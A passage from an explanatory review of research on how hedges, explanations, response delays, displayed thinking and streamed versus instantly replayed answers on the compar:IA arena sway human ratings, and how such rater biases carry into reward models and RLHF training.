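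Explanations supporting an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. It is less clear whether the explanations affected how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The improvement in the Theta experiment is small enough to be due to chance. The improvement in the exam experiment is larger, but Palod and colleagues report no significance tests in their main results, and with so few people the margin of error is nearly 20 points.

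The same uncertainty applies to two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these improved discrimination, but the difference was just as large, at 21.0 points, among people who saw the model's full working. Two-sided arguments did lead to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers.

In the Theta experiment, participants also rated on a seven-point scale how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. A preference dataset of such ratings would reward a convincing explanation of a wrong answer as much as an explanation of a right one.

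Sources helped people reject wrong answers, even though they clicked on the sources only about a quarter of the time. A source is more than a presentation effect because, unlike a confident phrase, it gives people information they can check against the answer.

### When hedges mislead

The puzzle experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a hedge, because the move and its description stayed the same. In one version, the researchers, who knew the correct pieces, hedged only the wrong moves. People accepted 36.4% of wrong moves in that version, compared with 57.1% when they had the description alone (p = .049). Acceptance of right moves hardly changed.

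No real system knows exactly which of its answers are wrong, so Poelitz and colleagues tested a more realistic version, in which a hedge appeared whenever the model's estimates of which piece the person meant were widely spread. This version hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of those wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the right ones fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, people were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the description alone, and may have been worse.

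Hedges strongly affected what people believed in both versions, but they improved people's judgments only when the hedges were accurate. A rater who prefers confident answers may therefore be ignoring a useful warning or rejecting a misleading one, depending on the model. Preference data can't show which without a separate fact check.

People can learn how well a model's hedges predict its errors if they find out when it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of their trivia game in which players learned the result after each question. When emphatic wording always accompanied right answers and hedges always accompanied wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

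Other players saw five emphatic but wrong answers among the first 20 questions and relied on them 73% of the time. In the last 30 questions the wording was reliable again, but these players made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for players who had seen five hedged but right answers. Early overconfidence seems to have hurt later decisions more than early underconfidence did, although each group had only 25 people. Raters who produce preference data usually get no such feedback, so they have less chance to learn which models' hedges to trust.

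The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had bilingual people play a similar trivia game in English and another language. Participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than on the same answers in English. Japanese speakers hedge more often in ordinary conversation, so a hedge may convey less doubt. The study measured reliance, not preference, but its results suggest that any penalty for hedges may differ in size between English and Japanese preference data.

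## Waiting time and displayed thinking in the laboratory

Raters can pick up cues before an answer begins. A wait or a message about what the chatbot is doing could suggest that more work went into the answer. Psychologists studied how people respond to signs of work long before chatbots were common.

### The effort heuristic and the labor illusion

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging how good something is by how much work it seems to have taken. In *The effort heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) tested it with a poem, two paintings, and medieval arms and armour, varying how long they told people each work had taken to make. They told some people that the artist had spent several times as long on the first painting as on the second, and told others the reverse. People gave higher ratings to whichever painting had supposedly taken longer. Self-described art experts relied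 on effort as much as novices did.

Later studies found limits to the habit. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, encouraged some participants to think good art takes effort and others to think it takes talent. The belief they had in mind affected what they inferred from an artist's effort. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, a study of everyday creativity, students gave lower ratings to drawings that had supposedly taken a lot of effort.

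Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, asked whether people also value the work that a computer appears to do. In their experiment, 266 people searched for the same trip on a simulated travel website. Some got their results at once. Others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw either just a progress bar or a progress bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Every version returned the same flights and prices.

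Participants then rated the service's quality, what they would pay for it, and whether they and other people would want it. Ratings averaged 5.36 out of 7 with the list and 4.96 without it, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They tended to fall as the wait grew, so people were rewarding the visible work rather than the delay.

In a second experiment, 118 people used two sites that returned the same results, one instantly and one after a wait. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

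Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion because the appearance of work mattered more than the amount. In one experiment, whether the service searched 3 or 36 sites made no significant difference to how much people valued it. In another, some people read a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait, while others watched the search happen. Those who read the list thought the service had searched more sites (53 on average, against 28), but they valued the service less.

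Visible effort did not make up for a poor result. On a simulated dating site, people who received an unattractive match valued the service at 2.47 if they had watched it search for 15 seconds, and at 3.24 if the match had appeared at once.

These participants rated the service as a whole, not the flights it found. Researchers need ratings of the answers themselves to find out whether waiting biases preference data.

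### A delay before the first word

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues collected such ratings for *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (2026). Their website used GPT-4o and waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing the first word of each answer. During the wait it showed a pulsing cursor but no message about thinking. The rest of the answer then appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone, or roughly 1,100 words a minute, which is several times faster than most people read.

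Each of the 240 participants experienced only one delay. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. After three tasks, they rated the chatbot's answers as a whole on seven qualities, each from 1 to 7.

Thoughtfulness ratings averaged 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. The 2-second group's average was significantly lower than both others, by about a third of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the 9-second group would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the 2-second group roughly 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

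Participants also rated usefulness higher after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but the 20-second group's ratings did not differ significantly from either. The delay had no significant effect on ratings of trust, clarity, relevance, how well the chatbot seemed to understand the task, or whether its answers met expectations.

Testing seven qualities makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, which gives about .007. The result for thoughtfulness (p = .007) is right at that threshold, but the result for usefulness (p = .028) is well above it, so the evidence for usefulness is weak. Tan and colleagues mention no such correction.

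The exclusions may also have biased the comparison between groups. Network problems sometimes lengthened the planned delay, and the researchers dropped 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% too long. An extra half-second was enough to exclude someone from the 2-second group, but people in the 20-second group could wait up to 4 extra seconds and stay in. The 2-second group may therefore have lost more people with slow connections, who could differ from other participants in ways that affect their ratings. Tan and colleagues do not report how many people each group lost.

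GPT-4o also wrote every answer live, in response to the participant's prompts. Random assignment should have made the groups similar at the start, but the delay could have changed what people asked. Twelve people reported adapting to the delay, seven of them in the 20-second group. One person in that group described putting as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid a follow-up. The number of prompts did not vary significantly with the delay, but the researchers did not compare what the prompts said, and fuller prompts may have produced slightly better answers.

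Participants' comments partly support the effort heuristic. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing, but 45% said the wait made little or no difference and 14% suspected a technical problem. Tan and colleagues also cite a study of image generators by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which people often took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was "thinking harder". As a result, they sometimes rated identical images higher.

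### Statements of what the chatbot is thinking

While users wait for an answer, many chatbots display either the working that leads to it or a short statement of what the model aims to do. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested the second kind.

In one experiment, 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a recent situation that had brought up difficult feelings. The chatbot replied to each with a brief suggestion. Before the reply, one group saw an emotionally supportive statement, such as a promise to validate the user's feelings, another saw a promise of expert guidance based on evidence, and the third saw no statement.

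GPT-4o wrote the suggestions from the same instructions in all three groups, so the advice was not designed to be more empathetic or expert when it followed a statement. The wording still varied because the model wrote a new suggestion for each problem.

The table gives the average ratings. The last two columns show how far each kind of statement moved the ratings compared with no statement, in standard deviations. Cox and colleagues do not report these standardised effect sizes, so they are calculated here from the paper's averages and standard deviations.

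| Rating | No statement | Supportive | Expert | Effect of supportive | Effect of expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

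Supportive statements significantly raised warmth, emotional responsiveness and overall empathy. Expert statements significantly raised understanding and trust. (The paper gives p = .0033 for the overall test on empathy, but the test statistic corresponds to about .03, so this is probably a misprint.)

Perceived competence did not differ significantly between the groups, but the study was too small to detect an effect of 0.29 reliably, so expert statements may make a chatbot seem somewhat more competent.

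Each statement stayed on screen for five seconds before the suggestion appeared, but the group that saw no statement had no matching delay. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the pause. One participant who saw a supportive statement liked that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". A group that waited five seconds in front of a blank panel would have separated the effect of the words from the effect of the wait.

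Both groups that saw statements had the same five-second display, so the comparison between them is fairer. Supportive statements scored 9.9 points higher than expert ones for emotional responsiveness (p = .047). The content of a statement therefore seems to matter apart from the delay, much as warm wording in an answer can make a chatbot seem more human.

An expert statement, rather like a source label, credits the advice to reliable research, and people may trust the advice more without new evidence that it is good. One participant said the display confirmed that the information came from reliable sources, although they had seen only the chatbot's own description of its aims.

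The statements also disappointed some participants, who expected a deeper or more personal suggestion than they received. One complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Users of the simulated dating site reacted similarly when a visible search produced an unattractive match.

### When people distrust a slow algorithm

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that slowness can also reduce trust in a machine. In one of their experiments, 486 people imagined working as sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm. The researchers described some predictions as arriving quickly and others slowly, but participants did not actually wait for them.

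On a seven-point accuracy scale, people rated the colleague's slow predictions at 4.85 and the quick ones at 3.34. They rated the algorithm's slow predictions at 4.69 and its quick ones at 4.91, a small but statistically significant difference (p = .03).

A later experiment used 12 football forecasts from a real algorithm. The 236 participants were split into two groups, one told that every forecast had arrived quickly and the other that every forecast had arrived slowly. On average, the first group rated the forecasts' quality at 4.68 and the second at 4.06. The gap grew from 0.44 points on the first forecast to 0.78 on the last, mainly because ratings of the slow forecasts fell.

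These results conflict less with those of Tan and colleagues than they seem to, because the two teams asked about different qualities. In the sales experiment, people thought a slow algorithm had put in more effort, but they did not think effort made its predictions more accurate. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that a delay made answers seem more thoughtful but no more trustworthy. A rater might therefore give a slow chatbot credit for its effort without trusting its answers more.

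Slowness lowered ratings of accuracy in one case but left trust unchanged in the other. Efendić and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how hard the task seems. A long wait may seem appropriate for a hard problem but suspicious for an easy one. In the sales experiment, 79% of those asked about an algorithm thought prediction was easy for it, while 81% of those asked about a person thought it was difficult.

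They tested this idea in two further experiments of 100 people each. They described a prediction as easy if nine or ten pieces of information were available, and as very difficult if only one or two were. When the prediction was difficult, people rated slow predictions as more accurate in both experiments. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one experiment and about equally accurate in the other. These results combine human and algorithmic predictions.

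People might therefore reward a chatbot for answering slowly when a question is hard but not when it is simple. Tan and colleagues did not ask how difficult their tasks seemed for an AI, so we can't check whether this explains their results. The delay's effect on thoughtfulness did not differ significantly between creative and advice tasks.

How people learned about the delay may also matter. A phrase such as "after an extensive delay" draws attention to the wait and makes it sound like a fault. In the sales experiment, even the question about accuracy mentioned the delay. By contrast, almost one in five people in Tan and colleagues' 20-second group reported no delay.

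Expectations may also have changed since 2020. Chatbot users can now often choose between a quick mode and a slower one meant to reason more carefully, which could teach them to associate waiting with better answers. Experience with chatbots could explain why people react differently to delays. Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues (2022) in which a delayed reply affected novices and experienced users differently.

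A delay might even improve people's judgment by giving them time to think. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, consider slowing down algorithms that help with important decisions, such as whether to grant parole. Tan and colleagues cite their work as evidence both that people can find slow advice more accurate and that a pause can help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A delay biases preference data if it makes all answers seem more accurate, but improves the data if it helps raters notice errors.

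### How quickly the text appears

The speed at which an answer's text appears, once it starts, may also affect raters. Chen and colleagues describe two experiments on this. In one, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied hedges, showed people the same AI-written texts at different speeds. They expected no effect on judgments of quality but found a small one. People gave the highest ratings to text that appeared slightly faster than the average person reads, which was also the speed they found most comfortable.

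In the other experiment, Jin and Gong (2026) compared responses that appeared word by word with responses that appeared line by line. People accepted the word-by-word responses more readily because they felt more immersed in them. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

Ease of reading could explain both results without the effort heuristic. People may find text easier to follow when it appears at a comfortable speed, and then rate the content higher because it was easy to read. Tan and colleagues' experiment cannot test this explanation because their text always appeared at the same speed, which was much faster than people normally read.

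An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing everyone the same text at the same readable speed, but telling half of them that it is a stored answer and the other half that the model is writing it now. If people prefer the answer they believe is new, perceived effort matters. If the two groups give the same ratings but both prefer this speed to seeing the whole text at once, ease of reading is the better explanation. The question matters in practice because Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect of text display in real votes on compar:IA.

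### Displayed reasoning and wrong answers

Tan et al. and Cox et al. asked for opinions on slogans, emails and personal advice, which rarely have a single right answer, so their results cannot show whether a delay or a display of thinking makes people more likely to accept a mistake.

Palod and colleagues' small experiment used exam questions with right answers, and seeing the model's full working seemed, if anything, to help people judge its answers. Working may help people who can check it, because it can show mistakes such as a wrong step in a calculation.

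A loan-approval experiment by He and colleagues (2025), cited by Cox and colleagues, is less reassuring. It compared conversational explanations with ones in a conventional format. The conversational version increased people's understanding and trust, but also made them rely too much on the AI's recommendations. The experiment did not display the model's reasoning before an answer, so it is only indirect evidence about thinking displays.

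A statement of aims, such as a promise to use reliable evidence, might be more misleading than displayed working because it contains nothing to check and can appear before a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Several of Cox and colleagues' participants said such statements made them more willing to follow the chatbot's advice. If that is true of advice in general, the statements would make people accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

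A direct test would show people a fixed set of right and wrong answers. Before each answer, some people would see a blank panel for five seconds, some a statement of aims for five seconds, and some the model's working. If half of people normally accept a wrong answer, researchers would need nearly 400 independent judgments of wrong answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%.

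## The same text streamed or shown at once in a public arena

Nearly all chatbots stream their answers, showing the text piece by piece as the model writes it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen and colleagues used votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena, to compare streamed answers with answers that appeared almost at once. In many cases the site showed the same text both ways.

A cost-saving measure made the comparison possible. In March 2026, compar:IA began storing answers in a cache so that it could reuse them when someone gave the same opening prompt to the same model.

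### How the cache worked

The cache filed each answer under the model and the visitor's first prompt, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. Each entry held up to five recent answers and expired after 48 hours without use. When a new prompt matched an entry, the software randomly chose whether to get a fresh answer from the model or replay a stored one. It made this choice separately for each of the two answers on screen.

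A fresh answer appeared as the model wrote it, over a median of 4.3 seconds. The developers wanted replays of stored answers to look similar, so their code split a long one into about fifteen pieces and paused for a fifth of a second after each. But a flaw in the server ended the pause whenever more text arrived for the other answer. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, and three-quarters took no more than 1.1 seconds. The site waited until both answers had begun before showing either, so a replay did not start earlier than the other answer, but it usually appeared in full while the other model was still writing.

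The random draw makes this an experiment. Fast answers normally differ from slow ones in many ways; for example, they tend to be shorter and they come from different models. But when two visitors send the same prompt to the same model and the cache holds a match, only chance decides which of them gets a replay.

Replays should be compared with fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt, because replays were more common for some models and prompts than for others. Across the whole sample, replayed answers came from smaller models on average. Within the same model and prompt, replays and fresh answers appeared at similar times of day to visitors with similar experience of the site, and the replays were only 1.3% longer. The share of eligible answers that were replays jumped from 42% to 74% in early April, so Chen and colleagues also adjusted for the week.

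The public data identify the replays but not the fresh answers that could have been replays. The researchers identified those fresh answers by applying the cache's matching rule to the conversation logs. They found 11,699 eligible answers between 16 March and 18 May 2026, of which 65% were replays. The reconstruction is imperfect because the site withholds some conversations, such as those containing personal data. For 6% of replays, the logs contain no earlier answer that the cache could have stored.

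### Replayed answers lost votes

When a replayed answer faced a fresh one, it won only 22% of the 474 decisive votes.

Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4, 95% confidence interval about 17 to 34). This main estimate uses all 1,005 decisive votes from conversations with at least one eligible answer, and adjusts for the prompt, the week and the pair of models.

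This calculation adjusts for the prompt and the models separately, so it is slightly less strict than a comparison within each combination of the two. The loss was similar, at 30.3 points, in a stricter sample of 363 votes where both answers were eligible and each one's display was chosen at random.

Termignon and colleagues, who designed the arena, listed response time among the possible biases in their data, but they expected the opposite effect. They thought faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable.

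### Identical words, different verdicts

Most replays show an answer that the same model had streamed to an earlier visitor. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed. With each text counted equally, the texts won 57% of these votes when streamed and 29% when replayed, a difference of 27.3 points (standard error 3.7).

Wording cannot explain this difference. But the streamed version always came first, so visitors were not randomly assigned to a version. Something else could have changed between the two showings, although the median gap was less than an hour. Adjusting for the opposing model and the length of its answer barely changed the estimate. The random draw does not have this weakness and gave nearly the same estimate.

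Visitors could also attach labels to their votes. Replays, which appeared all at once, were 21.0 points less likely than the fresh answers beside them to be called complete, 12.7 points more likely to be called superficial and 8.0 points more likely to be called incorrect. The differences were almost the same when the two answers had identical text, at 23.2, 12.2 and 7.0 points.

They may not have believed that any claim was false. The labels were optional, and someone who had already decided against an answer may have picked whichever criticism seemed to fit. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study who marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong may have done something similar.

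### The size of the effect on an arena scale

Converting the two percentages to log-odds makes the effect easier to compare with others:

shift in log-odds = ln(57/43) − ln(29/71) = 0.282 + 0.895 = 1.177

On the usual 400-point arena scale, one unit of log-odds is worth 400/ln(10), or 173.7 points:

shift in points = 1.177 × 173.7 ≈ 204

Arena calls its rescaling "purely cosmetic", since it changes the units but not the order of the models. The shift of about 1.18 is roughly twice the 0.56 that came from swapping "human" and "AI" labels in the experiment with Queneau's stories.

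The figure of 204 points is only an illustration, because Bradley–Terry scores compare one answer with another, whereas 57% and 29% are averages over strong and weak opponents. Averaging makes a shift in log-odds look smaller than it is. Suppose a streamed text meets weak and strong opponents equally often and wins 80% of votes against the weak ones and 34% against the strong ones, for an average of 57%. Replaying would have to lower its log-odds by about 1.5 against every opponent, or nearly 260 points, to bring that average down to 29%. Some opponents were also replays, which further complicates the conversion.

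A model's rating would not have fallen by 204 points either. Only about 7% of first answers in this period were replays, and a model's rating would drop only if the cache replayed its answers more often than those of its rivals.

### Other possible explanations

A replay might lose only because the answer beside it looked busier. Chen and colleagues tested this with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings visitors can give a single answer. When both answers were fresh, 5.6% received a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. Contrast with a fresh answer therefore seems to explain some of the penalty, but replays did worse even when nothing else on the screen was moving.

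Replays might also have changed who voted. Only 1,574 of the 6,898 conversations with an eligible answer ended in a vote of any kind. Among conversations with exactly one eligible answer, 32.2% ended in a decisive vote when that answer was a replay, compared with 29.0% when it was fresh. If replays caused that difference, about one in ten of the decisive votes on replays came from people who would otherwise have declared a tie or not voted.

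Nobody can identify those extra votes, so the researchers used economist David Lee's 2009 method to calculate bounds on the penalty. Removing the extra votes leaves a penalty of 28.9 points if they all went against the replay, or 39.6 points if they all went to it. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to 20.3–52.4 points, which still excludes zero. The method assumes that replays did not encourage some people to vote while discouraging others.

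Stored answers can also go out of date, for instance when the prompt asks for today's date. The table shows the penalty with such prompts excluded, along with results for other groups of votes.

| Votes included | Loss from replaying (points) | Standard error | Decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.8 | 4.4 | 1,005 |
| Without time-sensitive prompts | 24.7 | 5.8 | 789 |
| Without the prompt that drew the most votes | 24.3 | 5.0 | 943 |
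| Answers under 300 characters | 19.1 | 10.0 | 188 |
| Answers of 300 to 1,500 characters | 33.8 | 13.5 | 272 |
| Answers over 1,500 characters | 48.1 | 6.4 | 545 |

There is only weak evidence that the penalty grows with length, as we might expect if a large block of text is unpleasant to read. When the researchers tested for a steady change with length across the whole sample, the trend was not significant. The three estimates for length average about 39 points, well above the estimate for all votes, because the researchers fitted each one separately with its own adjustments for prompts and models.

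### Waiting for a streamed answer

A replay also finishes sooner than a streamed answer. To study the effect of time alone, Chen and colleagues analysed 324,029 conversations from February 2025 to May 2026 in which compar:IA streamed both answers. The median answer took 20 seconds.

They measured how much longer each answer took than was usual for that model and that amount of text. This delay could still depend on the question, since some kinds of text may be slower to produce, so they also used congestion, meaning how slowly the same model was answering other visitors that day. Heavy demand slows answers to every question, so it works rather like a random delay.

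Slower answers had no detectable advantage in the 80,205 decisive votes. The estimate based on congestion suggests that doubling the time changes an answer's chance of winning by between -5.4 and +1.4 points. This rules out a large benefit from slowness but not a moderate penalty. When the researchers did not account for which model was on the left, doubling the time lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 4.6 points, a result that was just statistically significant.

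This doesn't contradict the higher thoughtfulness ratings that Tan and colleagues found, because they delayed only the first word, whereas congestion could slow an answer at any point.

Outside the vote, longer waits did discourage follow-up questions. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 points. Most of the drop came from very long waits. The share hardly varied among the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, with a median wait of 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

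The evidence that slowness caused this drop is less solid than the size of the dataset suggests. The estimate based on congestion is similar, at 1.4 points per doubling, but it is barely distinguishable from zero and is no longer significant if the calculation allows for busy spells that last several days. Models also wrote slightly less reasoning on congested days, so their answers may have been a little worse.

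It is also unclear how much a lost follow-up question matters, since some people stop because they have what they need. But if waiting does make people leave, votes are a poor way to detect it, because delaying both answers gives neither an advantage.

In some arenas, waiting may also reduce the number of votes. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that offers programmers two code suggestions from different models and counts the one they accept as the winner. The tool holds back both suggestions until the slower one is ready, so that speed cannot favour either. The longer programmers waited, the less often they accepted either suggestion. Chi and colleagues reduced the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07 by pairing fast models more often. On compar:IA, by contrast, the congestion-based estimate showed no effect of slowness on whether people voted.

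Chen and colleagues found a similar loss of follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their transcripts. Users sent another message after 39.2% of the 4,378,514 replies. Making a reply almost three times slower lowered that rate by 1.3 percentage points in a simple comparison and by 1.8 points in one based on congestion. The second estimate came mainly from the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4 and later models, the same method estimated that slower replies slightly raised the rate, but the effect was not significant.

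### Effort or ease of reading?

Chen and colleagues consider the labor illusion and ease of reading, the same two explanations as the laboratory research. People may think little work went into an answer that appears all at once, or they may skim it. They may also take it for a stock reply that nobody wrote for the question. The votes can't separate these explanations. The finding that extra time earns no credit fits both main explanations, because the labor illusion also came from visible work and not from a longer wait.

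The laboratory study of text speed provides some evidence for each. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people ten short passages that GPT-4 had written in advance. The passages appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or at 600 words a minute with the letters in backwards or random order. One participant said the slow display gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power" and made the response seem more accurate. Many others preferred a speed that let them read along.

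Zhou and colleagues found that display style explained only about 2% of the variation in quality ratings, even though two of the five styles were deliberately hard to read. The much larger effect on compar:IA may come partly from how the arena collects votes. The researchers asked people to finish reading each passage before rating it, while arena visitors can skim. The visitors also had to choose between two answers, and a slight preference can decide the vote when the answers are otherwise similar.

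Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the effects of perceived effort and ease of reading. Everyone would see the same answers over the same total time, but some answers would unfold at a readable pace and others would appear mostly in a burst at the end. The researchers would tell half the readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If this reduced the penalty for a burst without making the text more comfortable to read, perceived effort would be the likely cause. If the penalty stayed the same, ease of reading would be the better explanation.

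The experiment could be small. Suppose bursts won 22% of votes against streamed answers, as replays did on compar:IA, and the information raised that to 36%, halfway to an even split. About 160 independent decisive votes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. However, a smaller penalty would not prove that readers had been judging effort, because the information might also stop a burst from looking like a stock reply.

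The proposed study would also test whether display changes what people believe. Before giving an overall opinion, readers would estimate how likely a specific claim in the answer is to be correct. The researchers would know which claims were true, so they could tell whether showing the answer all at once makes readers doubt true claims, false ones or both. They cannot learn this from the "incorrect" labels on compar:IA.

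### Short and repeated prompts

The cache could replay an answer only when someone repeated an earlier visitor's prompt. Many of these prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and others were longer exercises copied word for word. The ten most common prompts account for 62% of the eligible answers. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, so some visitors were probably doing an assignment. Visitors in this study asked a second question in only 8.8% of conversations, far less often than those in the larger study of waiting.

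People with a problem of their own might read both answers more carefully and pay less attention to how they appeared. But their questions would probably get longer answers, and the penalty was, if anything, larger for longer answers. Part of the penalty may also come from surprise, so the study cannot show how people would react on a service where answers usually appear all at once.

The developers fixed the server in October 2026, so replays should now pause between pieces as intended. The French Ministry of Culture includes response times in the arena data it publishes, which should help researchers check whether the penalty has shrunk. It may not shrink much, because even with every pause intact, a stored answer of 1,500 characters would take only about three seconds to appear. That is roughly 5,000 words a minute, close to the fastest speed in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and far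 too fast to read along.

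## How raters' biases enter reward models

When an arena or a developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to votes, they usually read the difference between two scores as a difference in quality. If raters also respond to a cue, the log-odds that they choose answer A over answer B have two parts:

log-odds of choosing A = (qA − qB) + b(cA − cB)

Here q is an answer's quality, c is 1 if the answer has the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and b is how much the cue sways raters toward an answer. If b is negative, an answer gets fewer votes with the cue than without it. If both answers have the cue, the second part is zero.

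### How a cue distorts a ranking

On compar:IA, visitors judged identical texts more harshly when the site replayed them all at once, a shift of about −1.18 in log-odds. Suppose b has this value and an arena compares two equally good models. The arena replays each of the first model's answers with probability 70% and each of the second's with probability 30%, independently.

| What the visitor sees | Share of votes | First model's chance of winning |
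|---|---|---|
| First replayed, second streamed | 49% | 23.5% |
| Both replayed | 21% | 50% |
| Both streamed | 21% | 50% |
| First streamed, second replayed | 9% | 76.5% |

Weighting each chance of winning by its share of the votes gives the first model 39% of the wins. Someone who fitted scores to these votes without knowing about the replays would place it 0.43 below an equally good model, or about 75 points on an Elo scale. Collecting more votes would narrow the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting the error.

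If the arena replayed both models equally often, two equally good models would each win 50% of the time, as they should, but real differences in quality would look smaller. A model that leads by 0.8 (139 points) should win 69% of votes. If the arena replays half of each model's answers, the model wins only 66.6%. It still ranks higher, but its lead appears to be 0.69 (120 points).

### Cues inside and outside the text

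A text-only reward model can detect a hedge, because the hedge is part of the answer. If raters penalise hedges, the reward model can learn to score each answer close to q + bc. The raters' choices don't record which part of that score reflects quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different scoring rules can explain the same choices, so a misleading feature can look just like a useful one, however much data the developer collects.

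The penalty a reward model learns can also exceed b. Zhou and colleagues found that language models' hedged answers were right less often than their emphatic ones. A reward model that cannot check the facts could therefore use a hedge as evidence of an error. This would improve its scores on average, but it would score correct hedged answers unfairly low.

Training can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, with a strength called β. At the point where the reward and this penalty balance, the formula that Lamparth and colleagues use implies:

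odds of a hedge after training = odds before × exp(score difference / β)

Suppose raters choose a plain answer over an equally good hedged one 62% of the time, so b is about −0.5, and the reward model learns this preference exactly. If the original model hedged half its answers and β is 0.1, the odds of a hedge fall by a factor of about 150, and the trained model hedges less than 1% of its answers. A real training run may stop well before this point.

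A reward model can learn the effect of a voice or a delay only through wording that tends to accompany it. In the example with unequal replays, suppose the first model writes in lists and the second in prose. The lists lose 61% of votes because the arena replays them more often, and a reward model trained on those votes would learn to score lists lower. If the arena replayed both models equally often, the reward model would not learn to score either format higher.

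The replays on compar:IA came from smaller models on average, so they correlated with features of the text. A reward model trained on the raw votes could therefore undervalue the way small models write. The effect would probably be slight, because replays were only a small share of the answers.

The French government publishes these votes, but its terms bar developers from training on answers from proprietary models and some open ones. Termignon and colleagues surveyed people who had requested the data, and about a third of the 25 who replied were using it to train models. They replied in October 2025, five months before the replays began, so the replays had not affected their data.

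A cue that both answers share can also bias a reward model if it changes how raters weigh the text. For example, listeners in *Same Words, Different Judgments* marked down an answer with invented dialogue that readers hardly minded. A reward model trained on the listeners' choices would learn to penalise such dialogue, even for users who read the answers.

### How reward models score hedges

In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five public reward models for biases. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which the company Skywork AI built from Llama and Qwen language models of different sizes. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa.

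The researchers used quiz questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They presented each answer either plainly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Only the phrasing changed, so the test isolates the hedge in a way that Hosking and colleagues' study of assertive and cautious answers could not. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of answering the questions should rank the four kinds of answer like this:

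right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

A hedge on a wrong answer belongs above the plain version because it at least warns the reader.

All five models ranked wrong answers backwards, scoring plain ones higher than hedged ones in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was the AllenAI model on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time. Adding a hedge to only the right answer also lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

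The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether a model could answer the question. On grade-school mathematics, the largest Llama-based Skywork model scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version every time, whether or not it had ranked the right answer first.

These were short quiz answers with a single hedging phrase, so the penalty may differ for a long answer with one doubtful sentence. But hedges clearly lowered scores when nothing else changed. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of answer openings had suggested this for one reward model.

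### An earlier test with confidence scores

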